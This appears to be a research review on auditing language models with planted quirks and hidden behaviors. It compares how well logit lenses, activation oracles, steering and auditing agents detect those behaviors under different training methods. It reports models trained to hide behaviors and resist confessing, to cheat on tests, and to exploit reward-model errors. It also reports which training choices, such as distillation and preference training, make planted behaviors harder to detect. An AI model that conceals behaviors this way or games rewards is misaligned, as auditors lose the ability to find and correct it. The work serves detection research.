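Because a more frequent quirk is easier to catch, the researchers tuned each method until the rates were similar. They measured the rates on 435 prompts meant to trigger the quirk. For OLMo, they were:

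| Quirk | Before quirk training | After quirk training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The match is good for submarines and looser for the other two. The Italian-food models' rates are within about five percentage points of one another, but the highest is more than one and a half times the lowest. Some of that gap is measurement noise, since each of these rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

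On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the quirk appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers and never in more than 1%. A language model that read only answers to such prompts usually couldn't guess the quirk. The exceptions were the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, and the researchers left all document-trained submarine models out of their main results.

The methods needed different amounts of training to produce equally strong behavior. Training the unmixed OLMo cake models, for example, took 960 documents, 2,688 preference pairs or 3,584 demonstrations, depending on the method. The comparison therefore shows how readable a quirk is at a given strength, but the amount of training varies along with the method.

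### How much readability varied

The researchers used four reading methods: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences in how layers organize information. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers applied all four methods to the difference between the quirky model and an earlier version of it, mostly on text unrelated to the quirk. For steering and the oracles, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk tried to guess it from the results.

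The differences could be large even between models that behaved similarly. All three submarine models brought up submarines in 75 to 81% of their answers to military prompts. But in OLMo's last layer, the logit lens gave words related to the quirk a combined probability of 69% after unmixed demonstrations, 21% after unmixed preferences and 3% when the quirk was part of the original preference training.

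For nearly every quirk and both base models, oracles and steering had their lowest or second-lowest scores on the models whose quirk was built into the original preference training. The logit lens was an exception in one case, where the Italian-food model trained this way had the highest score of its group. But that score came from the middle layer, where the researchers estimated that no Italian-food model rose above the noise. The order of the other training methods changed from quirk to quirk and between OLMo and Gemma.

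Chance doesn't seem to explain these differences. Changing the order of the training data had little effect on the cake models, although that quirk was generally hard to read anyway. The source of the data mattered more. Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted human data, even though both showed the quirk at similar rates.

#### Students that learn from a quirky model

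Szablewski and colleagues also used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the answers of another, the teacher. Each of the 61 models' main versions taught students built on the other base model, so a Gemma teacher had OLMo students. The researchers matched each student's quirk rate to its teacher's. The table shows how often guesses based on the activation oracles were right:

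| Models | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk built into original preference training | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Students were about 2.5 times less readable than directly trained models, and less readable on average for every quirk and both base models. This is evidence against the idea that narrow training is enough to leave a readable trace, because half of the students were also trained on narrow data, using only answers to prompts about the trigger topic.

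The researchers suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because the style of their training data is unnatural. A student model sees the quirk only in its teacher's ordinary writing. Its data also contain many answers without the quirk, because the researchers kept all the teacher's answers. If a teacher that favors Italian food shows this preference in 12% of its answers, the preference appears in a far smaller share of the student's training data than in demonstration data.

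Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. When the teacher was an ordinary model given a written instruction to show the quirk, its students were often easy to interpret. Those teachers showed the quirk in unrelated answers more often, and so did some of their students. A stronger behavioral signal may therefore explain the result.

### Does unrelated data hide a quirk?

Mixing unrelated text into the training data reliably weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' false-fact models, even when they added only one unrelated document for every ten about the false claim. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of the two kinds of text and found no such pattern. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the accuracy of the activation oracles in two cases, raised it in two and made almost no difference in four. Logit-lens scores fell somewhat more often than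 they rose, but many were too close to the noise to compare.

The choice of reading method explains part of the disagreement. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, applied a measure much closer to the original one to the same OLMo models. Like Minder and colleagues, they averaged the activation differences over many web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions, and translated each average into words with Patchscope. In four of the eight pairs, at most 0.2% of the words were relevant to the quirk with or without mixing. The other four were:

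| Models | Relevant words, unmixed | Relevant words, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cakes, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Italian food, preferences | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Submarines, demonstrations | 3.1% | 0.2% |

On this measure, mixing removed nearly all of the trace in three of the four cases that had one. It failed in the case most like the original experiment, which also used documents with false claims about cakes. An activation oracle may pick up information that Patchscope misses, so a quirk could disappear from the Patchscope reading but remain in the oracle's.

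The researchers also held different things fixed. Minder and colleagues kept the same false-fact documents and added other text, which also weakened the planted beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues retuned the training until the quirk was about as frequent as before. For the OLMo cake model trained on preferences, this meant using about 6,750 cake examples in the mixed version, compared with 2,688 in the unmixed one. The extra training could have restored a trace that mixing would otherwise have removed, but it can't explain every case, because some mixed models needed fewer quirk examples than their unmixed counterparts.

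The unrelated data may also matter. For training on demonstrations and preferences, the researchers took this data from a set of human-rated conversations, and later found that about 36% of the set was duplicates. Repeated conversations are a poor substitute for broad training. None of these explanations has been tested directly. A direct test would apply the same reading methods to models that differ only in what data the researchers mixed in and how they retuned the training.

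### Damage can hide a behavior

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that models more distorted by their training are harder to read, the opposite of what the overfitting explanation suggests. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation, to measure how much of the original model's ability each of 19 OLMo models from the same collection had kept. They also checked whether a language model could tell each quirky model's written reasoning from the original's.

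Training made some models considerably worse at conversation. The original OLMo scored 5.34 on MT-Bench. The cake model scored 5.14 when trained on demonstrations alone, but only 3.85 when conversations were mixed in.

The logit lens, applied to a model's own activations, found more words related to the model's quirk when the model had better kept its general abilities. After adjusting for differences between quirks, the rank correlation was +0.76 with MMLU, +0.61 with MT-Bench and +0.58 with the naturalness of the written reasoning. When the lens was applied to the differences between the model's activations and an earlier model's, the correlation with MMLU was only +0.16. The activation oracles' results had no significant relationship with any of the measures.

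The training method accounts for most of the pattern. Preference-trained models kept more of their abilities and also had higher logit-lens scores, so the correlation doesn't establish that general ability made the quirks readable. The scores were also tiny. In the submarine models, related words had a combined probability of less than 0.1%, including fragments such as "/sub" and "rail". The scores came from a layer where Szablewski and colleagues had found nothing above the noise without an earlier model for comparison. An untouched OLMo might produce some of the same fragments. If so, the lens would be measuring how close a model had stayed to its starting point.

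#### Retraining models with a hidden rule

A second collection of models, Pando, allows a better test because Wang and colleagues could compare the same models before and after retraining. Each model applies a hidden rule to details such as a car's brand and price to determine whether to buy it. The released models had learned by imitation to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers retrained 80 of them on preferences without changing the rules.

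Retraining restored much of the lost ability, and it improved the logit lens most in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Changes in the ability and naturalness scores explained 25% of the variation in how much better a language model could work out the rule with the lens.

In one model, the brand usually decided the answer. Across six cases in which it rejected a BMW, the word "BMW" appeared among the lens's top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterward. Using the readings from before retraining, the language model found a rule based only on price in four of five attempts, and that rule predicted 56% of new decisions. Using the readings from after retraining, it found rules based on brand and price in four of five attempts, and these predicted 74 to 77%.

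Changes need to be compared within the same rule, because a simple rule is both easier to guess and less damaging to a model's general ability when the model learns it. Before adjusting for the difficulty of the rules, every language-model method seemed to work better on models with higher general ability. This included a control that saw only ten of the model's answers, which general ability couldn't have helped because the answers followed the rule either way. The relationship disappeared after the adjustment.

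Narrow training can therefore make a model easier or harder to read. It can make a topic so prominent that it shows up even on unrelated text, as in the cake models trained on documents. It can also damage the abilities that an investigator relies on. A model trained to answer in one word may no longer explain its decisions when asked, and its activations may reflect the deciding detail less clearly. Which effect is stronger depends on the training and the reading method, so a method could look better or worse on a damaged model than on an undamaged one.

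### Models with biased medical judgment

To test this on more realistic behavior, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. The training data included similar cases without the trigger to teach the models when the bias applied. Of 603 trained versions, 163 showed the bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it.

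Preference training again did less damage than imitation. For the age bias, the preference-trained models kept 87.5% of the original model's medical accuracy on average, and the imitation-trained ones 74.1%. The researchers could reduce the damage further by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

In one age-biased model, setting q to 0.8 brought the model closer to the original without weakening the bias. At q = 0.6, the bias fell below the required level.

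These models left almost no trace of the kind Minder and colleagues found. Without mixing, at most about 1% of the translated words were relevant to the bias, even though all the training data were medical questions. This may be because the examples without the trigger penalized the models for applying the bias everywhere. The models also learned only which answer to choose, so they had little text whose topic or style they could absorb.

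Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data made the models' reasoning less natural, because there was almost no existing trace to hide and the conversations added a new one. In one comparison, 11.1% of the models' solutions to math problems used bullet lists, up from 1.5% for the original model, because the conversations contained many such lists.

Whether general ability helped a reader depended on the bias. The researchers measured what share of the words from the Jacobian lens related to the bias, and compared this with two measures of ability:

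| Bias | Correlation with medical accuracy | Correlation with MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | +0.49 | +0.29 |
| Gender | +0.01 | −0.40 |
| Age | −0.33 | −0.49 |

Healthier models revealed more about the race bias but less about the age bias, so no simple rule holds in either direction, at least for this method. The mixed result also makes it risky to generalize from the submarine models, where the correlation was positive.

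A language model acting as an auditor then investigated each model through conversation, with or without tools that used the model's internals. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Much of this difference came from how often the models' written reasoning used the patient's race, sex or age. When they chose the biased answer, their reasoning used race 79% of the time, sex 44% and age 9%. All three internal tools helped with the race bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. In one case, the steered model brought up lithium, which the patient had never taken, and the auditor spent the whole investigation on a bias involving that drug.

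### Training documents that describe the behavior

Larger models with more worrying behaviors show the same dependence on training method. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behavior in two ways, from documents and from demonstrations, and then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Combining the behaviors and methods gave 56 models.

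Before that second step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained ones on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This difference makes sense because the documents describe the behavior in words, as the findings of fictional evaluations, while the demonstrations only show it.

An investigating agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it could list ten guesses and succeeded if one was right. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stronger training.

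Methods that use a model's internals followed the same pattern. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the behavior was installed through demonstrations, with the same training against confession, success stayed at about 34% with or without them. With the stronger version of that training, they made the agent slightly worse on average, however the behavior was installed. Testing a tool only on the easiest models would therefore have overestimated its usefulness.

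The comparison between documents and demonstrations isn't fully controlled, because half of the demonstration data was ordinary conversations and the researchers didn't match the strength of the behavior between versions. The ranking also doesn't hold for the distilled students in Szablewski and colleagues' study, where students of document-trained teachers were somewhat harder to read than students of demonstration-trained teachers.

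A low score can also reflect mistakes by the agent using the tool. In one AuditBench model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. On another model, the same tool helped the agent discover a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool.

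#### A hidden objective spelled out in the training data

An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, shows the role of descriptive documents especially clearly. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, the systems that score an assistant's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing 52 fictional errors that reward models make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the five it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned a general objective as well as specific exploits.

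Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The breakthrough was finding the documents about reward-model errors. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

This model generalizes and can still be interpreted, but its interpretability may depend a lot on the documents it was trained on. Those documents explicitly described AI systems with this objective, which Marks, in a comment on the researchers' summary, called "plausibly quite important" for all the auditing techniques. When the model was given an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs contained information about the errors. Marks expected a rate of about zero if the same documents had been mixed into the model's original training. A model that developed the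 objective through rewards alone might have no descriptions of it to repeat.

### Reading a model without an earlier version

Most of the successful readings in Szablewski and colleagues' study needed an earlier model for comparison. In one submarine model, the lens gave related words a combined probability of 69% with this comparison, but about 0.001% when applied to the model's own activations in the same layer. Some of the differences between training methods also appeared only with a comparison. For the Italian-food models, activation oracles scored about the same across training methods without a comparison, but very differently with one.

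A developer usually has earlier versions of its own models, while an outside auditor may not. The choice of version also affected the logit-lens results, which changed widely when the researchers replaced the common ancestor with a model that had received the same ordinary training without the quirk. The oracle and steering results often stayed similar.

The matched experiments also used very small models and harmless quirks. Models with a billion parameters are probably too small for behaviors such as sophisticated deception. AuditBench covers larger models and more serious behaviors, but doesn't match the behaviors in strength. Even the most realistic of the seven methods changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect, but haven't tested, that quirks introduced earlier would be even harder to detect because they would be more entangled with everything else the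 model learns.
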